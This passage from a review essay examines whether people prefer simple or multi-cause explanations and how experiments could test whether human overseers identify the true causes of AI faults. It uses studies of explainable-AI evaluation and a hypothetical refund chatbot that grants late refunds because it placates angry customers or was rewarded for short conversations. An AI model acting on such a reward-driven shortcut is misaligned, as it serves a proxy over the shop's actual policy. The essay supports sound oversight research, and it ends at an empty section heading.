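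Subject matter also affected which explanations people preferred. Johnson and colleagues wrote puzzles about physical systems such as ultraviolet waves, living things, artefacts such as robots and clocks, and social situations such as the teamwork of a volleyball team. Some people judged which explanation was more common to begin with, or which accounted better for the effects. Another 390 people chose between the explanations directly. Negative averages again mean that people favoured one cause.

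| Subject | More common beforehand | Better account of the effects | Direct choice, causes always work | Direct choice, causes sometimes work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 | −2.76 | −2.15 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 | −2.59 | −2.15 |
| Artefacts | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

The subjects fall in almost the same order in every column, which fits a general belief that social events have many causes and physical events have few. A chatbot is an artefact, but it holds conversations, so it is unclear whether overseers would think of it more like a clock or more like a volleyball team.

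The last column is a problem for the theory. For social puzzles, people saw no advantage for one cause beforehand and a clear advantage for two causes afterwards. Combining these judgements should have led them to choose two causes, but they chose one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the percentages in the direct-choice puzzles discouraged people from using the number of causes as a cue to fit. Even if they are right, their experiments show a preference for complexity only in judgements of fit, which are one part of the overall judgement. Whenever people were asked which explanation was most satisfying or most likely, they favoured one cause on average.

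### When people already know the causes

In the puzzles so far, each extra cause made an explanation less probable. This doesn't happen in causal selection, because people already know which causes were present.

Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, told students about an unmanned sailboat that drifted to one place with the current alone and to another with the current and a wind. The students then said what the second arrival was due to, compared with the first. The wind was the only difference between the two trips, so anyone looking for what made the difference should have chosen it. Of the 40 students who read about both trips, 15 per cent chose the wind, 75 per cent chose the joint influence of the current and the wind, and only 10 per cent chose the longest option, which added the sailboat itself.

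A second experiment used pairs of statements such as "a stone does not dissolve in water" and "a piece of salt dissolves in water". About two thirds of the answers credited both factors, here the salt and the water, although only one differed between the statements. Wang and Zhu conclude that people want the set of causes that is sufficient for the effect and includes nothing unnecessary.

Earlier experiments of this type had found that people pick the factor that differs. Wang and Zhu attribute this to the answer sheets, which offered only single factors. But their own answer sheet may have biased people toward the joint option. The salt and the water do jointly produce the result, so a student who thinks the salt made the difference can still truthfully tick that option.

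*Plural Causes* avoids this difficulty by having people rate each combination of causes separately. In its first experiment, 356 people learned about a game in which John draws one ball from each of three boxes and wins if at least two are coloured. The chance of drawing a coloured ball was 5 per cent for one box, 50 per cent for another and 95 per cent for the third. John drew three coloured balls and won. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that he won because of each draw, each pair of draws and all three together. They favoured the explanations that named the most draws, even though two coloured balls were enough to win.

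People seem to have judged each pair of boxes as a unit, rather than adding up their opinions of the single draws. On their own, the 5 per cent box and the 95 per cent box got about the same ratings. Yet people rated the 50 and 95 per cent boxes together clearly above the 5 and 50 per cent boxes together. This makes sense because, when the chances are multiplied out, 95 per cent of all wins in this game include coloured balls from both the 50 and the 95 per cent boxes.

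### How strongly does an outcome depend on a pair of causes?

*Plural Causes* tests two mathematical models of such ratings. The one that fitted best overall, the counterfactual effect size model, treats a cause as important if it goes together with the outcome across imagined alternatives to what happened. It works in three steps:

1. Imagine many rounds of the game. In each round, every draw either keeps its actual result, with a fixed probability, or gets a new result according to its usual chances.
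2. Apply the rules to see whether each imagined round is a win.
3. Calculate the correlation between the cause and winning. A pair counts as present only in rounds where both draws succeed.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand if all three causes have a probability of 0.5, the outcome needs at least two of them, and no draw keeps its actual result. There are then eight equally likely combinations, and four of them are wins. For a cause X and a win W, the correlation is:

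r = [P(X and W) − P(X)P(W)] / √[P(X)(1 − P(X))P(W)(1 − P(W))]

A is present in four of the eight combinations, and three of those are wins, which gives (0.375 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 0.50. "A and B" is present in two combinations, both wins, which gives (0.25 − 0.125) / 0.217 = 0.58. All three causes are present in one combination, also a win, which gives (0.125 − 0.0625) / 0.165 = 0.38.

| Explanation | Wins when it holds | Wins when it does not hold | Correlation |
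|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 | 0.58 |
| A, B and C | 1 of 1 | 3 of 7 | 0.38 |

Adding B to A improves the explanation because A and B together guarantee a win. Adding C can't make the win more certain, and it makes the explanation fail to cover one more winning combination, the one with A and B but not C. So on this model, two causes are better than one or three.

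The rival model combines two questions: how often the outcome would disappear without the cause (necessity), and how often adding the cause would produce it (sufficiency). Take "A and B" in a round where all three causes occurred. With C still in place, A and B can fail to occur together in three equally likely ways, and only the absence of both prevents a win, so necessity is 1/3. Adding both always produces a win, so sufficiency is 1. The model weights sufficiency by the probability of the pair, 1/4, and necessity by the remaining 3/4:

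1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.50

The same procedure gives 0.33 for A alone and 0.63 for all three causes. A pair therefore scores higher than a single cause in both models, but adding a third cause raises the score in only one of them.

In the actual experiment, where the boxes were unequal, neither model captured how much people preferred pairs to single draws. *Plural Causes* suggests that people also value a full list of what happened. In line with this, people rated single draws lower if they had already rated the pairs, perhaps because the single draws then looked incomplete.

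### When two causes beat three

The second experiment tested whether people always prefer the explanation that lists more causes. There were now four boxes, A and B with purple balls and C and D with yellow ones, and John won if he drew two coloured balls that matched. In one round he drew coloured balls from A, B and D. The 311 participants could see that the yellow ball from D had not helped him win, and 260 of them gave "A and B" the highest possible rating. Adding D to any explanation lowered its rating, even though John had drawn that ball.

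In another round he drew coloured balls from all four boxes, so he had two winning pairs. People rated matching pairs 7.02 on average and mixed pairs, such as A and C, 4.90. They also rated "A and B" above "A, B and C" and "A, B and D". So people will leave out a known cause if it doesn't belong with the others.

When John lost, people went back to preferring longer lists. After he drew four white balls, explanations that cited three draws averaged 7.37 and those that cited two averaged 6.25. One white ball from each colour group is enough to lose, so a third white ball changes nothing. People rated the explanations as if losing required a white ball from every box, although they had passed a check on the rules. *Plural Causes* compares this with ordinary language, in which "John and Mary don't speak German" means that neither of them does. Both models needed an extra parameter for this idea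 to fit the losing rounds, and the researchers call the idea tentative. If it applies to failures generally, an overseer explaining why a safeguard failed may prefer to cite more causes than one explaining why it worked.

### Explanations from an artificial agent

Blom and colleagues studied Consensus, a program that reasons by explicit logical rules and can conclude, for instance, that a ship is fishing illegally. It records every step, so the researchers could turn the record into an explanation. They had three ways to shorten it: removing (1) repetition and trivial logical steps, (2) the rules that connect facts to conclusions, and (3) background knowledge.

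One study analysed the answers of 111 people recruited online, who compared shorter and fuller explanations of conclusions about shipping and weather. They rated whether each explanation was understandable, detailed enough, satisfying, complete and trustworthy. They generally preferred the fuller version, and for ten of the pairs the difference was reliable on all five questions, though by a lenient statistical standard. But the fullest explanations did no better than versions that left out repetition and trivial steps, and 65 per cent of the people who compared these two versions said the fuller one contained no additional helpful information. Five specialists with a defence background responded in much the same way.

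Blom and colleagues measure complexity by counting all the causes in an explanation, including the connecting rules. If people count only root causes, as Pacer and Lombrozo found with their alien diseases, the connecting rules don't add complexity, yet they were much of what people valued. One specialist needed the rule to learn that "illegal fishing activities" don't have to involve any fish. Background facts are root causes, and their value varied. The humidity level helped people understand a warning about thunderstorm asthma, but they didn't need to be told that 35 degrees is more than 25. The study is therefore better evidence that people want to see how the causes connect than that they want more root causes.

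Every explanation in this study came from the program's own record of its reasoning, so even the short ones were correct but incomplete. Overseers of a neural network have no such record. Blom and colleagues also did not test whether the fuller explanations led to better decisions, so the trustworthiness ratings show only that people found them more plausible.

### Do the two preferences really conflict?

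Sorting the experiments by task removes much of the conflict with the simplicity findings. People favoured one cause when they had to infer which diseases an alien or an elf had, but several when they already knew about the wind, the current or the coloured balls. Those who read about China or illegal fishing could have doubted what they read, but they were rating finished explanations and did not have to work out which causes were present. In the elf study, changing only the question reversed the direction of people's answers. Still, people do not always prefer longer lists in causal selection, since they left out the idle yellow ball.

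The choice of test materials has a smaller effect. People still preferred one cause when the puzzles were social rather than physical, but the preference was weaker by about one point on a scale of ten. They liked elaborate explanations more for complicated events, but also liked them for simple ones.

A third difference is whether the explanations compete. Someone who decides that Treda has Tritchet's syndrome no longer needs the other two diseases to explain the symptoms. The joined answer about China contains both of the shorter answers, so a person who prefers it rejects neither. The same is true of the sailboat, the boxes of balls and the fuller explanations of illegal fishing. This difference sorts the experiments about as well as the task does, but the two nearly always occur together. To separate their effects, researchers would need an experiment in which people are unsure which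 causes are present and have to judge both "A" and "A and B".

Overseers face that situation when they have found one cause and are deciding whether to add another. "B and C" can never be more probable than B with C left open, but it can be more probable than B without C if both causes contribute to the effect and the evidence supports both. Suppose an overseer knows that the refund chatbot misreads dates (B), and that this alone makes it grant 40 per cent of late requests. The reward for short conversations (C) would by itself make it grant 30 per cent. If the two causes work independently, together they make it grant 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58 per cent. Four in ten similar chatbots had such a reward, so the prior odds for C are 2 to 3.

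If the chatbot granted six of ten late requests, the likelihood ratio for adding C is:

(0.58/0.40)⁶ × (0.42/0.60)⁴ ≈ 2.2

The posterior odds are then about 3 to 2 in favour of both causes. If it granted only four of the ten, the ratio is about 0.5 and the odds are roughly 3 to 1 against C. An overseer who adds C because it makes the explanation feel more complete will add it in both cases.

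## How can an experiment show whether overseers choose the correct explanation?

An overseer who adds a cause because it makes the explanation feel complete will sometimes be right by luck. To tell luck from good judgement, experimenters have to know the correct explanation and score answers in a way that does not reward a lucky preference. The experiments below concern explanations of AI systems, some of which were simulated. None of the experiments compared one-cause with two-cause explanations, so the refund chatbot test described later is a proposal.

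### Establishing the correct answer

The most direct method is to plant a known cause of the AI's behaviour. *Two4Two* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) did this with computer-drawn animals made of eight blocks. A "Peaky" has one pair of arms moved inwards, and a "Stretchy" has both pairs moved outwards. The researchers let the arm positions of the two kinds overlap slightly, so that they did not always identify the animal. They also made colour and rotation differ between the kinds, so that using these features too would help a neural network tell them apart.

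Thirty people then studied a grid of 150 images, sorted by the network's score, and judged which features it relied on. Arm position was confirmed by 83 per cent, but only 43 per cent identified the colour bias and 47 per cent the rotation bias. Most people correctly rejected two irrelevant features, the animal's posture (90 per cent) and the background (83 per cent). People therefore missed causes more often than they invented them, and anyone who confirmed only arm position had found just one of the network's three causes. Participants worked from examples alone because Schuessler and his co-authors wanted a baseline that explanation methods would have to beat.

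Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that a network can do well on data with a planted cause without relying on that cause. The network may also rely on a cause that nobody planted, and then a participant who correctly identifies it is marked wrong. Experimenters should therefore remove the planted cause and check that the network's behaviour changes as expected.

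Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by not using a network. They drew wobbly curves, hid a peak or a valley at a random place in each, and told participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. Curves with a peak were class A and curves with a valley were class B, so the researchers knew the rule with certainty. But their simulated AI never made a mistake, so a correct account of the AI was also a correct account of the task, and the experiment couldn't show whether people notice an AI that follows a bad rule.

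González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, trained a language model to follow a bad rule for answering questions about a passage. The rule was to answer with the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. The model scored about 0.90 out of 1 at following the rule, so the rule explained its answers well but not perfectly.

Experimenters have to rely on counterfactual tests for a fault that nobody planted. Baer and colleagues warn that the results depend on how the experimenter alters the input, and that different versions of the test can give conflicting results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used an algorithm to change words in film reviews and got strange sentences such as "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two." A model's response to a sentence that no reviewer would write may reveal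 little about how it handles real reviews. The tests can also mislead when causes can stand in for each other, like the match and the lightning. An answer key built from counterfactual tests can therefore be wrong, so a participant who disagrees with it may have chosen the correct explanation.

### What to ask participants

Having people choose from a list of candidate explanations comes closest to the overseer's decision between explanation A and its rival, and the answers are easy to score. But the list gives people ideas they might never have had. Also, if they can pick only one explanation, researchers can't tell whether they believe in several causes. The animal study avoided the second problem by having people rate each possible feature separately.

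In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict what a model will do, rather than giving their opinion of the explanation. In Hase and Bansal's version, 32 students studied 16 decisions by a neural network and predicted what it would decide on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 decisions with explanations added and made the predictions again. Right and wrong decisions by the network appeared equally often, so nobody could succeed just by giving the true answer. Of five kinds of explanation, one clearly helped with a network that predicted people's income, raising the students' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. None clearly helped with a network that classified film reviews. Seeing the examples a second time could have helped by itself, which makes the lack of clear improvement more striking, although the margins of error were wide.

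Baer and colleagues ran a more controlled version in 2026 with 200 people. A coloured band on each curve marked the region the simulated AI had supposedly used, but not whether it had detected a peak or a valley there, so the explanation couldn't reveal the answer. For one group, the band covered the right region exactly. For the other three, it was shifted so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped that region. After 20 practice rounds, the groups correctly predicted 69, 62, 54 and 53 per cent of the decisions respectively, where guessing would give 50.

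Even with perfect explanations, some people did very well and others were near chance. Of the 51 people given these explanations, 23 got at least 16 of 20 predictions right, but only 12 of the 23 could say what the AI was looking for. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some of these 11 may have found the rule hard to put into words, but good predictions still don't prove that somebody holds the correct explanation. An overseer who wrongly believes A can predict just as well if nearly all late customers are angry.

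Asking such an overseer to predict the effect of a changed input should expose them, provided that the explanations imply different outputs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports an experiment in which 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions, for example after "Do all birds fly?" was changed to "Do some birds fly?". Accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent when people saw explanations written by GPT-4. With 100 questions of each of seven types, that difference could easily be chance. The type of change mattered more. When the altered question added relevant facts, people scored 76 per cent without explanations and 82 per cent with them. When another language model, GPT-3.5, had written the altered questions, accuracy fell from 56 to 54 per cent with explanations. An experimenter could therefore make the same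 explanations look helpful or useless by choosing different changes.

Some researchers save money by using language models as participants, but these experiments are weak evidence about human overseers. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker model by about 30 points on average and those of a stronger one by about 15. The language-model judge gave the same yes/no prediction as people only about 60 per cent of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found signs that language models used in this way often ignore the explanation and predict from what they already know about the task.

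With an open report, people have to find the cause themselves. Baer and colleagues asked 200 participants to describe the pattern the AI used, and 37 named it. Two coders sorted the answers independently and agreed on 86.5 per cent of them. Their kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.745, where 1 is perfect agreement. The coders settled the other 27 cases by discussion.

The people scoring reports on the refund chatbot should not know which version each writer investigated. A scorer who knows that B and C are the true causes might read C into a vague remark about impatient replies. The scorers would list the causes that each report names, and somebody else would compare the lists with the answer key. Blind auditing games apply the same kind of secrecy to whole investigations.

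### When people rely on what they already believe

Participants can also predict a model's answers well without using the explanation. If the model usually gives sensible answers, they can answer the question themselves and assume the model will agree. González and her co-authors call this belief bias, a term from psychology for judging an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable rather than by its logic.

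The researchers compared two ways of highlighting the ten words that most influenced a language model's answer. Plain gradients measure how much the answer would respond to a tiny change in each word. Integrated gradients have theoretical advantages and add up that response along a path from a blank input to the real one. In the first experiment, 123 people predicted the answers of a good model and the model trained on the bad rule. In the second, 48 people saw explanations from two models side by side and picked the model they thought would do better in real use.

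| Task | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the good model's answers | 79% | 84% |
| Predict the bad-rule model's answers | 69% | 58% |
| Pick the good model over the bad-rule model | 89% | 95% |
| Pick the good model over a mediocre one | 85% | 52% |

Earlier studies had mostly used tasks like those in the first and third rows, where integrated gradients look slightly better. In the other two rows, the control conditions, people's own beliefs were of little help. Plain gradients did better there, even though the good model was the same.

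Without any explanation, people predicting the bad-rule model gave the true answer to 48 per cent of questions and the model's actual answer to only 16 per cent. Highlights helped them a great deal, so belief bias can be reduced. But because of this bias, a test of overseers needs some chatbots whose faults are surprising. Someone who expects every chatbot to give in to angry customers will be right whenever A is true, without weighing any evidence.

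Picking the better model also doesn't show which explanations are correct. For the mediocre model, about half the comments on integrated gradients were complaints that the highlighted words were irrelevant. González and her co-authors note that this method may still be the more faithful one. If a model relies on irrelevant words, a faithful explanation should highlight them, even if they make the explanation less convincing.

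### Why ratings do not measure correctness

Researchers commonly ask people how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the system, which is easy to do. Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that such ratings can reward persuasion. If researchers keep refining the explanations people like best, the explanations may drift towards what people expect and away from what the model does. The paper reported no experiment, but later experiments have largely supported its argument.

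Hase and Bansal asked students to rate, from 1 to 7, whether an explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance that a student correctly predicted the system's output. The ratings may have been weakly related to correct predictions, but they could not replace the prediction test.

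Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people gave higher ratings to the explanations that helped them less when the AI was wrong. Participants judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients on a plate of food, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some explanations listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, and others showed similar plates. The 65 people who saw both kinds trusted the lists more, and most preferred them. But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly only 48 per cent of the time with the lists, compared with 63 per cent with the similar plates.

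Forward simulation would not have revealed this either. When another 183 people had to predict the AI's decisions, they were right 64 per cent of the time with both kinds of explanation, and they trusted the similar plates more. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a prediction task forces people to study explanations they would skim when making their own decisions. An experiment on overseers should therefore include the decision they will face, such as whether to approve a repair.

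In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 40 per cent of people shown explanations that were 70 per cent correct said they understood how the AI worked, although the group as a whole predicted its behaviour little better than by guessing. With perfect explanations, 59 per cent said they understood, and ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). With less correct explanations, most of these correlations were close to zero. The ratings were therefore least informative for people who can't check an explanation, who most need a warning.

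*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) compared useful explanations with placebo explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. Useful explanations improved people's scores, but survey ratings did not reliably distinguish them from placebos or from no explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) likewise concludes that researchers should not rely on subjective ratings without an objective measure.

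*Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, reporting that people gave higher ratings to reasoning text that led different models to the same answer. This result comes from only four combinations of models, and reasoning that several models can follow need not be what caused the first model's answer. Ratings are worth collecting to learn what overseers will accept, and comparing them with a test of correctness shows how often people accept incorrect explanations.

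### A test for the refund chatbot

To measure overseers' preference for simple explanations, experimenters can vary the true number of causes separately from the number given in an explanation. For each of many imaginary shops, they would train two chatbots that grant late refunds at the same rate. At the original shop, one chatbot placates angry customers (A), while the other misreads dates and was rewarded for short conversations (B and C). Other shops would have other faults. A separate group of people would first rate how believable each single cause is, so that the experimenters could match causes on believability and keep a readily believed cause, such as anger, from deciding the result.

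The participant plays an overseer. They learn that the shop's chatbot has either the single cause or the pair, with equal probability, and read a colleague's explanation that names one or the other. They then look at the evidence and accept or reject the explanation. Rejecting it means choosing the alternative. The two explanations for the original shop might be:

- "In training the chatbot learned to calm angry customers, and it now does so by granting them refunds."
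- "The chatbot misreads the dates in the refund policy, and its developers rewarded it for keeping conversations short."

Both explanations have eighteen words and two clauses. The second clause of the one-cause explanation describes how that cause works without adding another root cause. The wording cannot be identical, so another group should check that both are equally easy to read. Otherwise the test might measure a dislike of reading effort instead of extra causes.

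The evidence has to be good enough to settle most cases. Participants could see how many of ten late requests the chatbot granted as originally written, how many it granted when they were reworded in calm language, and how many it granted when the dates were unmistakable. They could also see how many a copy trained without the reward granted. If B and C are each enough to produce a refund, participants also need to see a test that removes both. Small samples keep the task from being trivial. The experimenters know the true refund rates from thousands of conversations, so they can compare participants' answers with those given by Bayes' rule, as Lombrozo did with her alien diseases.

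Suppose the results were as follows.

| True causes | Causes named | Explanation accepted | Answer amounts to "one cause" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 90% | 90% |
| One | Two | 20% | 80% |
| Two | One | 65% | 65% |
| Two | Two | 55% | 45% |

On average, people answered "one cause" in 85 per cent of one-cause cases and 55 per cent of two-cause cases. They also accepted 57.5 per cent of the explanations, although only half were correct, so they were slightly too willing to agree with their colleague. Having the colleague propose one cause and two causes equally often separates this willingness from the simplicity preference. If the colleague had always proposed one cause, the willingness to agree would have looked like part of that preference.

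### Scoring the answers by signal detection

These overseers were right in 85 per cent of one-cause cases and 45 per cent of two-cause cases, or 65 per cent overall. The overall figure does not show whether they found the evidence hard to read or leaned towards one answer. Signal detection theory measures this difficulty and this bias separately. Gaube and colleagues recommend it for thinking about how people monitor AI systems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that equal performance can conceal a shift in how much evidence people require.

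The theory assumes that each case gives the overseer an impression of how strongly the evidence favours one cause rather than two. These impressions vary even between cases of the same kind, forming one bell curve for one-cause cases and another, equally wide, for two-cause cases. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, written d′, as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the point at which the overseer starts answering "one cause", measured from the midpoint between the centres.

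Both come from the z-score of a percentage, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area below it. For 85 per cent it is 1.036 and for 55 per cent it is 0.126, so:

d′ = 1.036 − 0.126 = 0.91

c = −(1.036 + 0.126) / 2 = −0.58

A d′ of 0 would mean that people answered "one cause" equally often whether there was one cause or two. At 0.91, they can tell the cases apart, but not well, and would be right about 68 per cent of the time if they leaned towards neither answer. A c of 0 would mean no leaning. Here c is negative because people say "one cause" even when their impression slightly favours two. The same leaning would give a positive c if the experimenter treated "two causes" as the signal.

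Three groups with the same accuracy can be very different:

| Group | "One cause" when there is one | "One cause" when there are two | Correct | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards one cause | 85% | 55% | 65% | 0.91 | −0.58 |
| No leaning | 65% | 35% | 65% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Leans towards two causes | 45% | 15% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.58 |

Better evidence or training in how to read it might help the middle group. The other two groups already read the evidence slightly better, but they lose that advantage because each tends to favour one explanation.

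In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and attached accounts of how carefully the recommender had checked its work. The auditors caught at least 99 per cent of the errors on average, however detailed the account was. But as the accounts became more detailed, the most susceptible auditor went from wrongly rejecting 58 per cent of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96 per cent. Its accuracy would have dropped sharply, but an accuracy score alone would not show that it was rejecting correct recommendations rather than missing errors. People might well respond to detail in the opposite way.

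Leaning towards one answer is not always a mistake. With a d′ of 0.91, a criterion of −0.58 would be the best policy if about 63 per cent of faults had one cause and both kinds of error were equally serious. In the proposed test it is a bias because half the faults have two causes and participants know this. Experimenters could check that participants use this information by telling some of them that 20 or 80 per cent of the chatbots' faults have one cause, and building the cases to match. *Represented but misread* (2026) used a similar change, with language models as judges, because it should change the criterion but not sensitivity. If d′ changed too, the two measures would not be separating sensitivity from leaning.

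Perfect scores also cause a practical problem, because the z-score of 100 per cent is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can recognise AI teammates, used a common correction that adds 0.5 to the number of answers being counted and 1 to the number of cases. Someone who answers "one cause" in all 20 one-cause cases then gets 20.5/21, or 97.6 per cent, which has a z-score of 1.98.

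### Chance and confidence

When two answers are equally common, guessers get 50 per cent right on average, but about one in fifty will get 15 or more out of 20 right by luck. In Baer and colleagues' groups where 70 and 55 per cent of explanations were correct, none of the 98 people scored above 15, so even the best scores there could have come from guessing.

To show that an explanation helps, an experiment needs a comparison group that gets the same evidence without it. Scoring above chance is often not enough, because people may do so without the explanation. Hong and Roth's participants, for example, scored 61 per cent before seeing any explanation, partly by assuming that the model would repeat its earlier answer. Open-ended reports have no fixed chance level, but experimenters can estimate one by scoring each report against the answer key for a different chatbot.

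Participants should also state how likely they think each answer is to be right. People are well calibrated if, for example, they are right in 80 per cent of the cases where they say 80 per cent. If the overseers in the invented results always said 80 per cent, they would be slightly underconfident in one-cause cases, where they were right 85 per cent of the time, and badly overconfident in two-cause cases, where they were right 45 per cent of the time. An average over all cases would hide most of this.

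The Brier score combines confidence and accuracy by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. These overseers would get:

0.65 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.35 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.25

Someone who chose by tossing a coin and always reported 50 per cent confidence would also score 0.25. The overseers choose correctly more often than chance, but their overconfidence cancels that advantage in the score.

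When Hong and Roth's participants saw explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy hardly changed. This looks like overconfidence, but the ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't be checked against the share of correct answers. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also found that confidence rose without a reliable gain in accuracy, though its judges were language models.

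### How many participants, and which ones?

A single overseer's scores are very imprecise. For someone who judged 20 cases of each kind and got the percentages above, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 0 to 1.8 for d′ and from about −1.0 to −0.15 for c. Experimenters need many overseers, and should calculate each person's scores before averaging, because pooling answers from people with different leanings makes them look less sensitive than they are.

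Baer and colleagues planned for 50 people per group, which would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points if individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. In the group with perfect explanations the standard deviation was nearly 24, because people tended either to grasp the rule or to miss it. As a result, they could not tell whether explanations that were 85 per cent correct were worse than perfect ones. They estimated that scores were 6.6 points lower with the 85 per cent explanations, with an interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. They also found no significant difference between the groups whose explanations were 70 and 55 per cent correct. Unlike the first result, this one is evidence that the difference is small, because they could rule out a drop of 10 points or more.

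Adding participants does not make up for testing too few chatbots. If a thousand people judge the same two chatbots, the result may depend on something odd about those two. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgements but based their main statistical tests on the 19 tasks, because repeated judgements of one task are not independent evidence.

Most of the human participants in these studies were students or people recruited online. Lay participants are suitable for finding out whether a leaning exists, and abstract materials such as block animals keep any of them from having an advantage in prior knowledge. But these materials also prevent experts from using what they know. González and her co-authors suggest that engineers might make better use of the highlights that confused their participants, and *Beyond Satisfaction* mentions evidence that experts' ratings are more informative than other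 people's. An engineer who has repaired twenty chatbots may know how often faults occur in pairs, or may have learned to suspect the same cause every time. Experimenters who want to know how auditors will perform have to test auditors. Since few auditors are available, each should judge many cases, including some in which the cause they usually suspect is not the real one.

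## What else makes people accept a wrong explanation?

Overseers can accept a wrong explanation for reasons that have little to do with how many causes it names. One is prior belief, as when an auditor suspects the same cause every time. People also look for evidence where it is least informative, explain machines by purposes the machines may not have, and feel that they understand a system because somebody has told them a lot about it. Three of the studies below asked people about an AI system or something presented as one. The work on how people search for evidence comes from general psychology, so applying it to overseers is an extrapolation.

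### Explanations that match what people expect

People rate an explanation of a model highly when it looks the way they expected. Pafla, Larson and Hancock call this explanation confirmation bias in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024). An overseer who already believes that the refund chatbot placates angry customers (A) will be impressed by a highlighting tool that picks out "furious", but may decide the tool is no good if it picks out "3 April" instead. Pafla and colleagues noticed this bias in themselves while preparing their study. They approved of highlights that matched the words they would have chosen and were frustrated by the others.

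In the study, 136 people recruited online judged whether an AI had correctly answered questions about short texts. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. Most people also saw explanations, which supported the wrong answers as well as the right ones. Some explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced a language model, according to integrated gradients or a similar method. Others highlighted the words that earlier participants had picked to justify their own answers. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

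People found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, rating them 1.2 points higher than integrated gradients on a five-point scale. They also rated the human highlights higher in quality than integrated gradients, but only when the answer was right. Pafla and colleagues suggest that people broadly agreed on which words mattered and gave higher ratings to highlights that matched their view.

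This supports the bias only indirectly, because nobody asked participants beforehand which words they expected. The machine highlights could also look scattered, and people took longer over integrated gradients, so they may have disliked the extra effort. The people who made the human highlights were explaining their own answers, so those highlights could not be a correct explanation of an AI's answer. Participants must have liked them for some reason other than correctness.

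To test this directly, experimenters would plant a cause in a model and ask people which words they expect the model to rely on. They could then independently vary whether an explanation matches that expectation and whether it is correct. The belief-bias experiment by González et al. comes closest to this test, since its participants complained about highlights that may have been correct.

Pafla's participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers and rejected only 29 of the 544 right ones. Explanations did not clearly help them. People judged 81 per cent of the answers correctly with integrated gradients, the lowest-rated kind of explanation, 79 per cent on the same questions without an explanation, and 72 per cent with human highlights, but these differences could be due to chance. A more reliable result is that people who trusted the AI more did worse (a correlation of −0.38). Half the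 answers were wrong, though, so distrust was a good policy here and would be less useful with a more accurate AI.

Using prior beliefs is not itself a mistake. Bayes' rule requires it, and a tool that highlights only commas is probably broken. The mistake is to let a belief decide which evidence counts and then treat that evidence as new support for the belief. Suppose the overseer thinks A is three times as probable as its rival. In any one conversation, the tool picks out an angry word with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if the rival is true. After ten conversations, five with an angry word and five without, the evidence cancels out:

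3 × (0.6/0.4)⁵ × (0.4/0.6)⁵ = 3, or odds of 3 to 1

An overseer who dismisses the five results that don't fit as faults in the tool gets a different answer:

3 × (0.6/0.4)⁵ ≈ 23, or odds of 23 to 1

The probability of A has risen from 75 to 96 per cent on evidence that favours neither explanation.

In *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018) expect something similar when people read rules that a computer has extracted from data, such as "mushrooms with a white veil and a foul smell are poisonous". An analyst with a theory may pick out the rules that support it and disregard the others. The review applies twenty psychological findings to such rules but reports no experiments on people reading them.

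Some of the twenty biases could give overseers a belief they did not start with. People find a statement more believable after seeing it several times, even if it is false. Rule-finding programs often produce many overlapping rules, so an overseer might read thirty rules that mention angry customers and all describe the same few conversations. People also pay too little attention to sample size. In one experiment, participants were asked whether a small or a large hospital would have more days on which over 60 per cent of the newborns were boys. Only 22 per cent correctly chose the small one. An overseer who makes the same mistake will be more impressed by a rule that held in 9 of 10 conversations than by one that held in 80 of 100.

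### Testing only the cases that should fit

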